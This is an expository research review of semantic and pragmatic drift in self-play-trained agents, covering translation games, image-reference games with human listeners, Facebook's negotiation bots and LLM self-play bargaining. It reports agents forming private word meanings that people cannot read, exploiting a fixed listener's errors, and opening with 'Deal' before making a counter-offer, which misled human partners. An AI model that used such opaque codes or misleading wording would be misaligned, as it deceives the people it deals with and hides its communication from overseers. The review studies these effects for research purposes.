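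Both messages are ungrammatical, so although they are evidence that self-play can give an English word a new meaning, they don't show this happening in a fluent sentence. Lee and colleagues saw such flips mainly in models trained on the task reward alone, less often in those with the language-model reward, and never in those that also had grounding. They give no counts for this comparison and don't say which reward the "punk" model was trained with.

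It makes sense that a fluency reward would discourage this flip, because "punk" is rarer than "child" in most English text and so lowers the language model's score. The reward would do little against a flip to an equally likely word.

### BLEU, missing readers and model size

BLEU penalizes harmless rewording as well as changed meaning. In the rock example, the English reference is "a child sitting on a rock formation", although neither the French nor the German caption mentions a formation. A perfect translation of the French would therefore lose points.

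Translation researchers have long known about this weakness. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) cites work suggesting that a sentence may have billions of valid translations, while a test usually supplies only one as a reference. Adding human-written paraphrases to the references made BLEU scores agree better with human judgments, but only to a limited extent.

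Even so, BLEU is a better guide to meaning than perplexity is. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) took translation errors marked by human annotators and sorted them into errors of meaning and errors of fluency. In 26% to 33% of the pairs of translation systems, one system was better on meaning and the other on fluency. BLEU gave the better score to the system that was better on meaning in 71% of these pairs, and the perplexity of a modern language model did so in 38%. When the researchers constructed an artificial set of systems that varied more evenly in meaning and fluency, the figures were 59% and 47%. All of these systems were ordinary translators, so a wrong word was a mistake and not part of a code that a trained listener could read.

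Another result suggests that the conflict isn't limited to agents that train together. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves that accuracy and naturalness trade off in translation, and recommends plotting systems on both scales instead of giving them a single score. Lee and colleagues similarly reported English BLEU alongside fluency, which revealed that the two measures disagreed.

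BLEU's weakness matters little for the large effects in the translation game, because output like "table table table" is clearly not a harmless rewording. The weakness matters more for the difference of one or two points between the systems with and without grounding, where the argument depends partly on the word counts and example sentences.

Lee and colleagues had no human readers, so they could not measure how often a person would have misunderstood a message or failed to notice that anything was wrong. They also report no test in which a held-out listener, a translator from outside the pair, received the drifted English. Such a test would have shown how much of the correct German depended on private uses of words. Translation is also a poor setting for detecting pragmatic drift, because the speaker has to convey the whole source sentence and so has little freedom to choose among true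 things to say.

The agents were small even for 2019. Each was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time, with a single layer of 256 units. Sullivan and Koller have since found drift in much larger models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with a reward for the final answer. They had no reference text to compare the reasoning with, so they showed other language models growing portions of it without the question and asked them to guess the answer it led to. For two of the three models they trained, the reasoning was harder to follow after training on reward than after training on worked solutions. For the third, which could solve many of the problems before training, there was almost no difference. The readers were again machines, and their failures could come from broken grammar as easily as from words with new meanings.

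## Image-description experiments with human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues checked how people read the agents' messages, which nobody did in the translation game. They used a referential game in which the speaker describes one of two pictures, and tested each speaker with both people and the artificial listener it had trained with.

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 synthetic images with captions such as "Jenny is scared of the bear". The researchers kept a tenth of the images for testing and made two sets of 1,000 pairs from them. The results below are for the difficult set, in which the target and the distractor look alike.

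The first test measured how well human captions could work. A person played the speaker and sent one of the target image's existing captions. When the speaker picked a caption at random, without seeing the distractor, human listeners chose the right image 81% of the time. When the speaker saw both images and picked the most helpful caption, listeners succeeded 97% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the difference suggests that the existing captions usually include one that tells the listener enough.

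The artificial listeners score how well each image matches the message and pick the image with the higher score. The fixed listener learned this from human-written captions, which the researchers selected with a simple rule that favoured captions sharing few words with those of the distractor. The researchers also collected 400 human judgements per speaker, mixing messages from similar speakers within each session so that participants wouldn't get used to any one speaker's habits.

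### The speakers

One speaker starts with no English. It sends strings of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100 and learns only from the reward, so it has to invent a code.

All the other speakers build on a captioning model, which learned to describe images from the human captions. Two of them use this model without any reward and don't take the distractor into account. The "greedy" one takes the most probable word at each step, and the "sample" one draws 20 captions and sends the most probable.

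Reward fine-tuning continues to train the captioning model on the listener's reward, with or without a KL penalty. Multi-task learning trains on the reward and the human captions at the same time, with the captions weighted at 0.1 or 1.

The last two kinds are rerankers. They leave the captioning model unchanged, let it propose 20 captions of the target, and learn from the reward which one to send. A reranker sees both images but can't write anything itself. The product-of-experts reranker chooses caption s with a probability proportional to

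r(s | target, distractor) · c(s | target)^λ

where c is the probability the captioning model gives the caption, r is a learned preference for that caption given the two images, and λ is 0 or 1. With λ at 0, the reranker ignores how probable each proposal was. The noisy-channel reranker uses

q(target | s, both images) · c(s | target)

where q is the speaker's own estimate of the chance that a listener who receives s will pick the target. The two values of q for a pair of images have to add up to 1, so a caption that the speaker considers equally suitable for both gets one half. The preference r has no such tie to how well a caption separates the images.

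### Joint success was a poor guide to human success

The gap in this table is the joint-human gap, in percentage points. The last column gives the average log-probability of a message as English, so numbers closer to zero mean more fluent English.

| Speaker | Joint listener (%) | Human listeners (%) | Gap | Fluency, log p(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98 | 50 | +48 | – |
| Captioning, greedy | 77 | 78 | −1 | −8.63 |
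| Captioning, sample | 78 | 77 | +1 | −8.71 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82 | 62 | +20 | −442.00 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79 | 69 | +10 | −11.75 |
| Multi-task, weight 0.1 | 94 | 71 | +23 | −18.08 |
| Multi-task, weight 1 | 90 | 69 | +21 | −10.68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 | +11 | −10.18 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91 | 78 | +13 | −8.95 |
| Noisy channel | 83 | 86 | −3 | −10.02 |

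The invented code worked almost perfectly between the agents, but people who saw it could only guess. Among the nine speakers that started from English, the multi-task speaker with a weight of 0.1 ranked first with its joint listener but sixth with people. The noisy-channel reranker ranked first with people and fifth with its joint listener.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If people succeed on a proportion p of n judgements, the standard error is

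√( p(1 − p) / n )

For greedy captioning, with p = 0.78 and n = 400, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 4 points either way. The interval for a difference between two speakers is wider, at 5 or 6 points either way. The noisy-channel reranker's 8-point lead over greedy captioning is therefore unlikely to be chance, and Lazaridou and colleagues also found it statistically significant. The product-of-experts reranker's 3-point lead could easily be chance. These intervals assume independent judgements and omit variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

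The fixed listener predicted human success much better than the joint listeners did. For the nine speakers that started from English, its success rate differed from the human rate by about 2 points on average, compared with about 11 points for the joint listeners.

### Fluency and the other automatic measures

A very bad fluency score was a sign that people would do poorly. Fine-tuning without a KL penalty produced messages such as "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions, and people did worse with this speaker than with any other that started from English. Among the speakers that wrote recognisable sentences, the fluency score was little help in predicting people's success. Greedy captioning had the best score, −8.63, and people succeeded 78% of the time. The noisy-channel messages scored −10.02, making them about a quarter as probable as English, but people succeeded 86% of the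 time.

Two other comparisons lead to the same conclusion. The product-of-experts reranker with λ = 0 and the multi-task speaker with a weight of 1 had nearly the same fluency, but human success differed by 12 points. Raising the multi-task weight from 0.1 to 1 improved fluency by more than 7 nats but did not measurably improve human success.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures could predict which individual messages people would understand. For each speaker, they compared the scores of messages that led people to the right image with the scores of those that didn't. Fluency scores differed significantly for three of the nine speakers. Their measure of semantic drift, the probability of the message given the target image, didn't differ significantly for any speaker. The best predictor was the share of a message's content words that also appeared in human captions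 of the target, which differed significantly for six speakers. The share of three-word runs that also appeared in the captions differed significantly for five.

None of the four measures predicted human success with the noisy-channel speaker, the one people understood best, and none takes the distractor into account.

In one example, the product-of-experts reranker described a tent on the ground with the fluent but incorrect message "the tent is in the tree". The researchers interpreted this as a shift in which "tree" had come to mean the ground. But the captioning model wrote the sentence and the reranker only selected it, so the error may have been an ordinary captioning mistake that happened not to hurt performance with the joint listener.

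### When every caption is true

A speaker that writes its own captions can fail with people because it describes the picture badly, regardless of any conventions it has formed with its listener. To remove this cause of failure, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioning model's proposals with human-written captions of the target, so the product-of-experts reranker could only choose among those. Every message was therefore good English and true of the target, unless an annotator had made a mistake.

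They then varied which parts of the two agents the reward could change. Each agent processes images with a ResNet, an image-recognition network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. In the first version, both ResNets stayed frozen while the reranker trained. In the second, the reward also changed the speaker's ResNet, and in the third it changed both ResNets.

| Parts the reward could change | Joint listener (%) | Human listeners (%) | Gap |
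|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88 | 92 | −4 |
| Reranker and speaker's ResNet | 92 | 90 | +2 |
| Reranker and both ResNets | 96 | 88 | +8 |

The joint listener improved with each step, while people did slightly worse. In the third version, the agents scored 8 points higher than people, even though the speaker was sending sentences that people had written about the target.

The gap widens by 12 points, which is well outside sampling error. However, 8 of those points come from the joint listener's improvement and only 4 from the decline in human success. If each human figure comes from 400 judgements, the 95% interval for that decline runs from about zero to 8 points. The researchers also report 93% in another comparison for what appears to be the first speaker in the table, so a difference of about a point means little.

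The size of the human decline matters because the agents may just have become better at seeing the pictures. If only the listener had improved, the speaker's captions would have stayed the same, and so would human success. If the speaker had improved too, and both agents had kept to the ordinary meanings of words, its captions should have become more helpful to people. A decline fits neither case. It does fit a private convention, but it could also arise if the speaker still used English literally and had learned to mention small details that the trained listener notices and people overlook.

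A rough calculation shows that the joint listener did much better than guessing on captions that didn't help people. If people always succeed when a caption separates the images and guess when it doesn't, their 88% success rate implies that 24% of the captions left them guessing. Even if the joint listener made no mistakes on the other 76%, it would need to be right on about 83% of the unhelpful ones to reach 96% overall. If people also make errors on 3% of the clear captions, the share of unhelpful captions falls to about 19%, and the accuracy the listener needs on them falls to about 79%.

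### How "Mike has a hat" could pick out one picture

The way the joint listener chooses a picture suggests how "Mike has a hat" could lead it to the right one even though Mike wore a hat in both. The listener turns the caption and each image into lists of numbers, then scores each image by multiplying its entries by the caption's matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the hat adds 5.0 to the score of both pictures, while another entry, which tracks brightness, adds 0.3 to the darker picture and subtracts 0.3 from the lighter one. The listener then picks the darker picture without needing a separate definition of "Mike has a hat" as "the dark one". Training could strengthen this small difference in score, as it did with "undamaged" in the warehouse.

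Lazaridou and colleagues suggested two explanations, brightness and a yellow hat, which differ in how easily people could guess the convention. A yellow hat might stand out, and some people might also reason that a speaker who mentions a hat probably means the more noticeable one. Nobody would guess a rule about pixel intensity. A listener with no convention would still pick the right picture half the time, so a single success can't rule out luck.

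Because the pictures are synthetic, the researchers could have recoloured the hat in one picture or darkened the whole scene and checked whether the listener changed its choice. They report no such test, so both explanations remain conjecture.

An earlier experiment shows that trained agents can rely on low-level properties of images. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, had two agents play a game in which the speaker saw a pair of images and sent one of 100 symbols to identify the target. The agents were right 100% of the time on new pairs of photographs. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, which shows no objects, the agents were still right 95% of the time. When the researchers swapped which of the two noise inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that the symbols expressed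 a comparison between the two inputs, such as which had more of some low-level property, rather than naming anything in them.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes how agents can easily win such games by computing a short code from an image's low-level content, perhaps even from its pixels. These results make the brightness explanation of the hat caption plausible, but they don't confirm it. The agents in the noise experiment started with no English, so nothing made their symbols likely to take on ordinary meanings.

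Tsvilodub and Franke's *Evaluating Pragmatic Abilities of Image Captioners on A3DS* (2023) gives a better idea of how often a listener succeeds without a helpful caption. They repeated the multi-task training with computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room. Each picture has six known features, such as the object's shape and the colours of the wall and floor, so the researchers could check automatically whether a caption named anything true of the target and false of the distractor.

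| Features the two pictures shared | Captions naming a difference (%) | Joint listener (%) | Expected if it guessed on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 82 | 92 | 91 |
| At least two | 58 | 89 | 79 |
| At least three | 53 | 86 | 76 |

These figures are for agents trained on random pairs of pictures. The last column is calculated from the second, assuming the listener always succeeds when the caption names a difference. When the pictures had little in common, the content of the captions can account for nearly all of the listener's success. When the pictures were more similar, the listener did about 10 points better than that content can explain.

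That surplus could come from private uses of true words or from false ones, since a speaker that consistently called blue objects green would be just as useful to its listener. Some captions were also ungrammatical, and Tsvilodub and Franke leave open how much structural drift explains their results. They had no human listeners, so their data show that the agents communicated something beyond the literal content, but not how a person would have understood the captions.

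### Retraining with a fixed listener

Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained four speakers with rewards from the fixed listener, which could not learn private uses of words.

| Speaker | Human success after training with the joint listener (%) | Human success after training with the fixed listener (%) | Fixed listener's own success after that training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 69 | 75 | 81 |
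| Multi-task, weight 0.1 | 71 | 68 | 80 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81 | 86 | 93 |
| Noisy channel | 86 | 87 | 88 |

With human listeners, the fine-tuned speaker gained 6 points and the product-of-experts reranker gained 5. The other two changes are well within sampling error, and even these gains are borderline if each figure comes from 400 judgements. The average improvement across the four speakers is about 2 points. The noisy-channel reranker had little room to improve, since people already understood its output about as well as the human captions selected by the simple rule (87%).

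Before the retraining, the fixed listener was right on 71% of the multi-task speaker's messages, the same as people. Once it supplied the reward, it was right on 80% and people on 68%. The listener had not changed, so the two agents can't have produced this 12-point gap by adapting to each other. The speaker probably learned to write messages that the listener misread in ways that led it to the correct answer. Fixing the listener keeps its interpretation of words from shifting, but a speaker can still exploit its mistakes.

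The same approach has worked better with a stronger listener. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioning model on rewards from CLIP, a large, frozen network that matches images with text. They then asked people to use captions to pick the target from ten similar images. People succeeded 36.2% of the time with captions from the original model, 47.6% with captions from the trained model, and 42.8% with the human captions that came with the images. Each kind of caption was tested on 500 sets of images. At one judgement per set, the improvement over the original model is clear, but the lead over the human captions could be chance.

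Those human captions were texts that had accompanied pictures on the web, and many made little sense without the page around them. One described its image only as digital art. Training made the model's captions less like this human text, with BLEU falling from 7.3 to 3.9, but more useful to people. Captions that differ more from human reference text therefore don't always communicate worse.

Testing such a speaker with the listener that trained it would overstate how well other listeners can understand it. In *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023) used CLIP to guide the choice of words, then tested the captions with a network of a different design, trained on different data. They also tested the captions with people, because captions that work for several networks can still mislead people. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener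 Gaze* (2026) models the human listener more closely. The reward comes from a listener trained to predict where people look as they interpret a description, so the speaker learns from the process of understanding as well as its outcome.

### What else can produce a joint-human gap

Two speakers in the study by Lazaridou and colleagues did no learning, so they could not have formed a convention with anyone. One sent a random human caption of the target, and the other sent the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions. The joint listeners trained on these messages succeeded 74% and 73% of the time, and people succeeded 81% and 87% of the time. The gaps, joint listener minus human, are −7 and −14 points, presumably because people understand human captions better than a small network does.

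A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that people and the joint listener read the messages in the same way. If a listener reads less well than people but scores as well as they do, it may be relying on a private convention. The gaps of −3 for the noisy-channel reranker and −4 for the first true-caption speaker are also compatible with some drift.

The gap can also be large without joint training. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) took two existing models, one for captioning and one for image retrieval, that had never trained together. They tested every combination of writer and reader on sets of ten nearly identical video frames.

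| Reader | Human captions (%) | Machine captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3 | 12.8 |
| Retrieval model | 16.3 | 50.0 |

A random guess is right 10% of the time, so the machine captions hardly helped people. The researchers had chosen the sets so that the retrieval model would score exactly 50% on these captions. On the full collection it scored 27.9%, still well above its 17.4% on human captions. Both models used CLIP to process images, which may be why the retrieval model could use the other model's captions. Similarly, *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models can independently arrive at codes that outsiders struggle to read if the models' designs and training are alike.

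In this crossed design, the same people judged both kinds of caption. All of them did well above chance on the human captions, so carelessness can't explain their failure on the others. The researchers also included very easy questions and excluded anyone who got more than one wrong.

In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, one session contained only the fine-tuned and multi-task speakers. People did poorly with all of them, and the session included no human captions to show whether participants were paying attention. Inattention is unlikely to explain the whole result, because about a third of the answers would have to be random clicks to lower a true success rate of 81% to 71%. But it could explain a difference of a few percentage points, and some of the speakers differ by no more than that.

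Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, measured pragmatic drift without using the joint listener. They compared how often people succeeded using an agent's messages with how often two people succeeded at the same game, using 1,000 games for the speakers. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with and never played two games in a row with the same one, so they had little chance to learn its habits. This measure doesn't depend on how well a trained listener recognizes images. But it also counts as drift any shortfall from human play caused by vague captions in ordinary English.

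## Negotiation and dialogue with human partners

In the image game, a person reads one caption and picks a picture. In a dialogue, people can ask about a message that puzzles them and the agent has to respond, so misunderstandings can be noticed. But failures are harder to explain, because people may understand every word and still reject the agent's proposal.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

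Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group studied a negotiation game in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two players have to divide five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, that both can see. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection, but they can't both get all 10 points.

The players exchange messages until one declares a deal. Each then separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If the entries match, the players score the value of what they received; otherwise, both get zero. Players can also give up after ten turns, again for zero points. A deal therefore requires both players to accept a split and understand it the same way.

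Pairs of crowd workers played the game and produced 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn. Even these human pairs reached a deal only 80.1% of the time.

A small recurrent network learned to imitate these dialogues word by word. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In one example from *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides on the work, its partner says "I'll take everything" and the network answers "Sounds good to me!"

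To make it bargain better, the researchers let one copy of the network learn from its scores in games against another copy. For the word at position t in a dialogue of T words, the learning signal was

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is the agent's final score, μ is the average score so far, and γ is 0.95. Words near the end get the most credit or blame. A word 20 places before the end gets about 36% as much as the last word.

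The researchers trained only one copy of the agent and kept the other frozen, because the agents had moved away from human language when both were learning. After every four reinforcement updates, they also made one supervised update on human dialogues, which moved the learning agent's language back towards what people write.

### The story of a secret language

Lewis's slides include some of the garbled text from self-play. One message starts "balls have zero to me" and repeats "to me" many times, and another ends in a row of full stops. In June 2017 Facebook explained in a blog post, *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, that the researchers froze one agent because two learning agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

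Weeks later, alarmed headlines about dangerous machines spread through the British media. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) traced them to that one post. In some versions, Facebook had shut the agents down in a panic. The Independent later explained that the researchers changed the experiment because they wanted agents that could talk to people, not because they were afraid of the results. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" for treating a change to an experiment's parameters as the unplugging of an AI, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017).

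It isn't clear that the garbled text was a language. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* quotes an article that cites a Facebook spokesperson as saying such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. That would fit a working code, but the two agents' entries could also match without one. Three books, two hats and a ball can be split in 24 ways, so two agents choosing at random would agree about 4% of the time, and two with the same default split would agree far more often. The researchers could have tested for a code by scrambling the messages and checking whether the agents still agreed.

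The agents that Lewis and colleagues went on to test with people wrote readable English.

### More deals with the simulated partner, fewer with people

Some of these agents also planned ahead with a method called rollouts. Before each turn, the agent drafted 10 possible messages and simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, using its own network to generate both sides. It then sent the message with the highest expected score.

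Lewis and colleagues tested four agents with the imitation agent and with crowd workers. They told the crowd workers that their partner was human. The scores in the table are out of 10 and count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Deals with imitation agent (%) | Deals with people (%) | Agent's score with people | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement | 89.9 | 67.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
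| Imitation with rollouts | 92.9 | 72.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement with rollouts | 94.4 | 57.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The agent with both reinforcement and rollouts reached the most deals with the simulated partner and the fewest with people. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent. Because it reached fewer deals, its overall score was nearly the same as the imitation agent's.

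Perplexity gave little sign of this. Lewis and colleagues used each agent's network to score messages that people had written, rather than using a fixed language model to score the agent's own messages. On the test dialogues, perplexity rose only about 7% after reinforcement learning, from 5.47 to 5.86. The network could still predict human messages almost as well as before, but the score doesn't measure how natural the agent's own messages were.

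There is no perplexity figure for the agents with rollouts. The researchers instead had each agent rank 2,083 human messages and checked where the message a person had actually sent ranked. Its average rank was 522 for the imitation agent, 518 after reinforcement learning, 844 with rollouts alone, and 860 with rollouts and reinforcement learning together. By this measure, rollouts moved the agents much further from human choices than reinforcement learning did.

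Lewis and colleagues warn that such a divergence does not necessarily mean the language is worse, because the agent may be making different strategic decisions about what to say. An agent that refuses a poor offer in perfect English will look unusual if most people in the data would have accepted it.

### "Deal", followed by a counter-offer

The agent that used reinforcement learning and rollouts often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then proposed something else. In an invented example, it is offered one hat and replies, "Deal, I'll take both hats and a ball." People found this frustrating.

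Lewis and colleagues offer one explanation. In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" often come at the end, and the other player rarely continues to bargain. A network trained on those dialogues therefore predicts that a partner will accept after such a message. The same network plays the partner during rollouts, so opening with "I agree" could raise the estimated score of whatever demand follows.

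Rollouts could make a rare phrasing common. Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts combine "Deal" with a counter-offer. At least one of 10 independent drafts will then do so about 40% of the time. If the simulations always favour that draft, the agent will send such a message on about 40% of its turns, even though its network was fairly likely to write each message anyway.

If the explanation is right, this is a form of pragmatic drift. A person takes "Deal" as acceptance of the last offer, while the simulated partner responds to it as a sign that the dialogue is nearly over. The two agents had no private convention, because the partner was frozen and never learned a new use of the word. The learning agent instead exploited an expectation its partner had already picked up from human dialogues, much as a caption writer can exploit the mistakes of a fixed listener.

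The habit might also be an ordinary lapse. Lewis and colleagues discuss it as a problem of keeping several sentences coherent, and a small network could fail to keep a sentence consistent with what it had just written. If so, the phrase should appear about as often with rollouts as without them, whereas rollouts should make it more common if the agent chose it for its effect on the partner. Lewis and colleagues give no counts that would distinguish these explanations.

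Someone who reads an acceptance followed by a new demand can see the contradiction and ask about it, whereas a caption such as "Mike has a hat" gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### Hard bargaining

Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed deals largely to aggressive bargaining. People's conversations with the agent that used reinforcement learning and rollouts averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. The agents trained or guided by reward tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the compliant imitation agent than on people. In an example from the slides, the agent repeats "I will take the balls and hat" to a person who understands the demand, asks whether the agent is reading their messages at all, and eventually refuses to deal.

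The agreement rate alone can't show how much the confusing use of "Deal" added to the problem, because it doesn't separate conversations in which someone refused an offer from those in which both players thought they had a deal but entered different splits. More refusals would suggest hard bargaining, though annoyance at the wording could contribute. More conflicting entries, especially after messages that opened with "Deal", would suggest misunderstanding.

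An experiment could separate the two more directly. Researchers could show people the same counter-offer with and without "Deal" at the start, ask what they think the agent is proposing, and record whether they accept. If people understand both versions equally well but reject both, the problem is the offer. If removing "Deal" improves their understanding and they accept more often, the wording had been preventing some deals.

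Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, provide some of the missing evidence by changing what the agents wanted. They reproduced the standard training and then tried a "fair" reward,

x − 0.75 · |x − y|

where x is the agent's points and y is its partner's. A split that gives the agent 9 points and the partner 3 is worth 4.5 under this reward, while a 6–6 split is worth 6. In another version, the agent kept its selfish reward but trained with a partner that was itself a hard bargainer. Conversations that reached 20 messages without a deal scored zero, so this agent had more chance to learn that stubbornness could cost it everything.

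Each agent then had about 100 conversations with people. The standard agent failed to reach a deal in 19.8% of them, compared with 5.2% for the agent with the fair reward and 9.7% for the one trained with a hard bargainer. All three began from the same imitation model, learned from the same human dialogues and went through self-play, so general damage to their English from self-play is unlikely to explain the difference. The results fit hard bargaining well, though the agents' wording may have changed along with their goals.

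With about 100 conversations per agent, the advantage of the fair reward is clear, while the 95% interval for the other improvement barely excludes zero. The standard agent failed less often here than in the 2017 experiment, where the reinforcement agent without rollouts missed a deal with people 32.7% of the time. The two studies recruited people from different platforms and paid them differently, so this comparison is weak evidence about the agents.

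### A cooperative game with a human questioner

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested a game called GuessWhich in which both players want the same thing, so hard bargaining can't explain a failure. A person sees a pool of similar photographs and a short machine-written description of one of them, the secret picture. The agent can see which picture it is. The person asks the agent nine questions and then clicks on pictures until they find the right one.

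The researchers compared two versions of the answering agent. One had only learned to imitate human answers about pictures. The other had gone on to train with an artificial questioner, using reinforcement learning. In an earlier test by Abhishek Das and colleagues with about 10,000 pictures, this training improved the secret picture's average rank from about 1,000 to about 500.

People played 560 games, half with the supervised answerer and half with the self-play answerer. They needed an average of 6.86 guesses (95% interval ±0.53) to find the secret picture with the supervised answerer and 7.19 (±0.55) with the self-play one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and people rated the two answerers about equally on fluency, accuracy and four other qualities.

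A second measure, the average of one divided by the number of guesses, gives more weight to finding the picture early. It was 0.27 for the supervised answerer and 0.25 for the other, with intervals of 0.03 either way. (Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this comparison the other way round in their text, but the difference is too small to matter.)

These results don't show that the answerers were equally good. If the two sets of games are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 guesses in favour of self-play to 1.1 against it, so self-play could have had a small benefit or caused a moderate loss.

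Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the answerers with artificial questioners on the same task, and those results don't support the idea that the agents had developed uses of words that only the artificial questioner understood.

| Questioner | Guesses with supervised answerer | Guesses with self-play answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised agent | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Self-play agent | 4.7 | 4.7 |

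Changing the answerer made little difference even when the questioner was artificial. Games with the self-play questioner took 4.7 guesses with either answerer. If the self-play answerer had used words in a way its training partner understood, that partner should have done better with it than with the supervised answerer. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the questioner, and a person played that role in the human games.

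The earlier test changed both agents at once, so it couldn't show which one had improved. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest also testing the artificial questioner, which seems to have improved more, with a human answerer.

### Language models that learn from their own games

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the item-division game with a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers trained the model further on the dialogues with above-average scores, then used two copies of the updated model in the next round. Both players therefore changed together, which had led agents away from human language in the 2017 work. The main experiment also included no training on human dialogues of the game.

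The researchers tested two versions of the game. In the semi-competitive version, players scored only their own points, as in the original. In the cooperative version, each player received the sum of both players' points, up to 19. They collected 1,175 dialogues between people and the models. In the table, "score after" is the highest average reported during training, and the final column gives deals after ten rounds.

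| Goal and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before (%) | Deals after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 96.4 |
| Semi-competitive, person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 76.5 |
| Cooperative, copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 91.0 |
| Cooperative, person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7 | 64.0 |

Scores with people rose sixfold in the semi-competitive game and about two and a half times in the cooperative one. Self-play therefore doesn't always make agents harder for people to work with, even when both sides are learning.

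Before training, the model often invented items, forgot its own point values or broke the rules for making a proposal. Most of the gain from training came from completing more games. In semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, scores showed no clear upward trend over the rounds (a correlation of −0.04), so the model had not become noticeably better at negotiating with people.

The effect on diversity depended on the goal. Dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank in the semi-competitive game, while in the cooperative game dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded, perhaps because players had more reason to share everything they knew.

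Liao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated a player's values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% in semi-competitive games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones. On a sample of 100 messages, GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' own 92% of the time. This check can detect false statements, but it would miss agents using true statements as a private code.

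Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the language held up better than in 2017. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to adapt closely to itself, and a stronger language model may be more robust. A model trained on text from many people might also behave somewhat like a varied group of partners, so playing with a copy of itself would be less like playing with a single partner.

Longer training may have hurt performance with people. Scores with people in the cooperative game began to fall before the tenth round. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues trained the model on successful semi-competitive games played by GPT-4 before starting self-play. Its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds and dropped to 3.6 in the third, while its score with a copy barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6. When they started from human games instead, the score with people dropped by only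 0.2 points in the third round, so the larger drop may be partly noise.

The models also remained 20 to 27 percentage points less likely to reach a deal with a person than with a copy of themselves. Liao and colleagues attribute part of this gap to human error. Some people didn't finish reading very long messages and then entered the wrong split. The researchers had paid people mainly for points to encourage care, after finding that the 2017 payment scheme gave people a reason to finish as quickly as possible.

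### When a copy succeeds and a person fails

The clearest shift of meaning came in a third version of the game, in which each player's reward was their own points minus the other player's. At the end of a game, each player has to submit the items they are claiming for themselves, but after self-play the model submitted the items the other player should receive.

Suppose two players divide three books, two hats and a ball, and agree that the first gets one book and both hats. Normally the first player submits "1 book, 2 hats, 0 balls" and the second submits "2 books, 0 hats, 1 ball". If both reverse the meaning of a proposal, they submit each other's lists, which still add up to the full collection, so the game accepts the deal. But if the first player is a model that reverses proposals and the second is a person who reads them normally, both submit "2 books, 0 hats, 1 ball". Their claims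 add up to four books, no hats and two balls, so the deal fails.

The reversal works like the swap between "child" and "dog". The model became better at reaching deals with itself but not with GPT-4, and in preliminary games with people it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time. The proposals show that self-play can reverse the meaning of a readable message, but they are entries in a fixed format, so they aren't evidence that ordinary sentences drifted in the same way.

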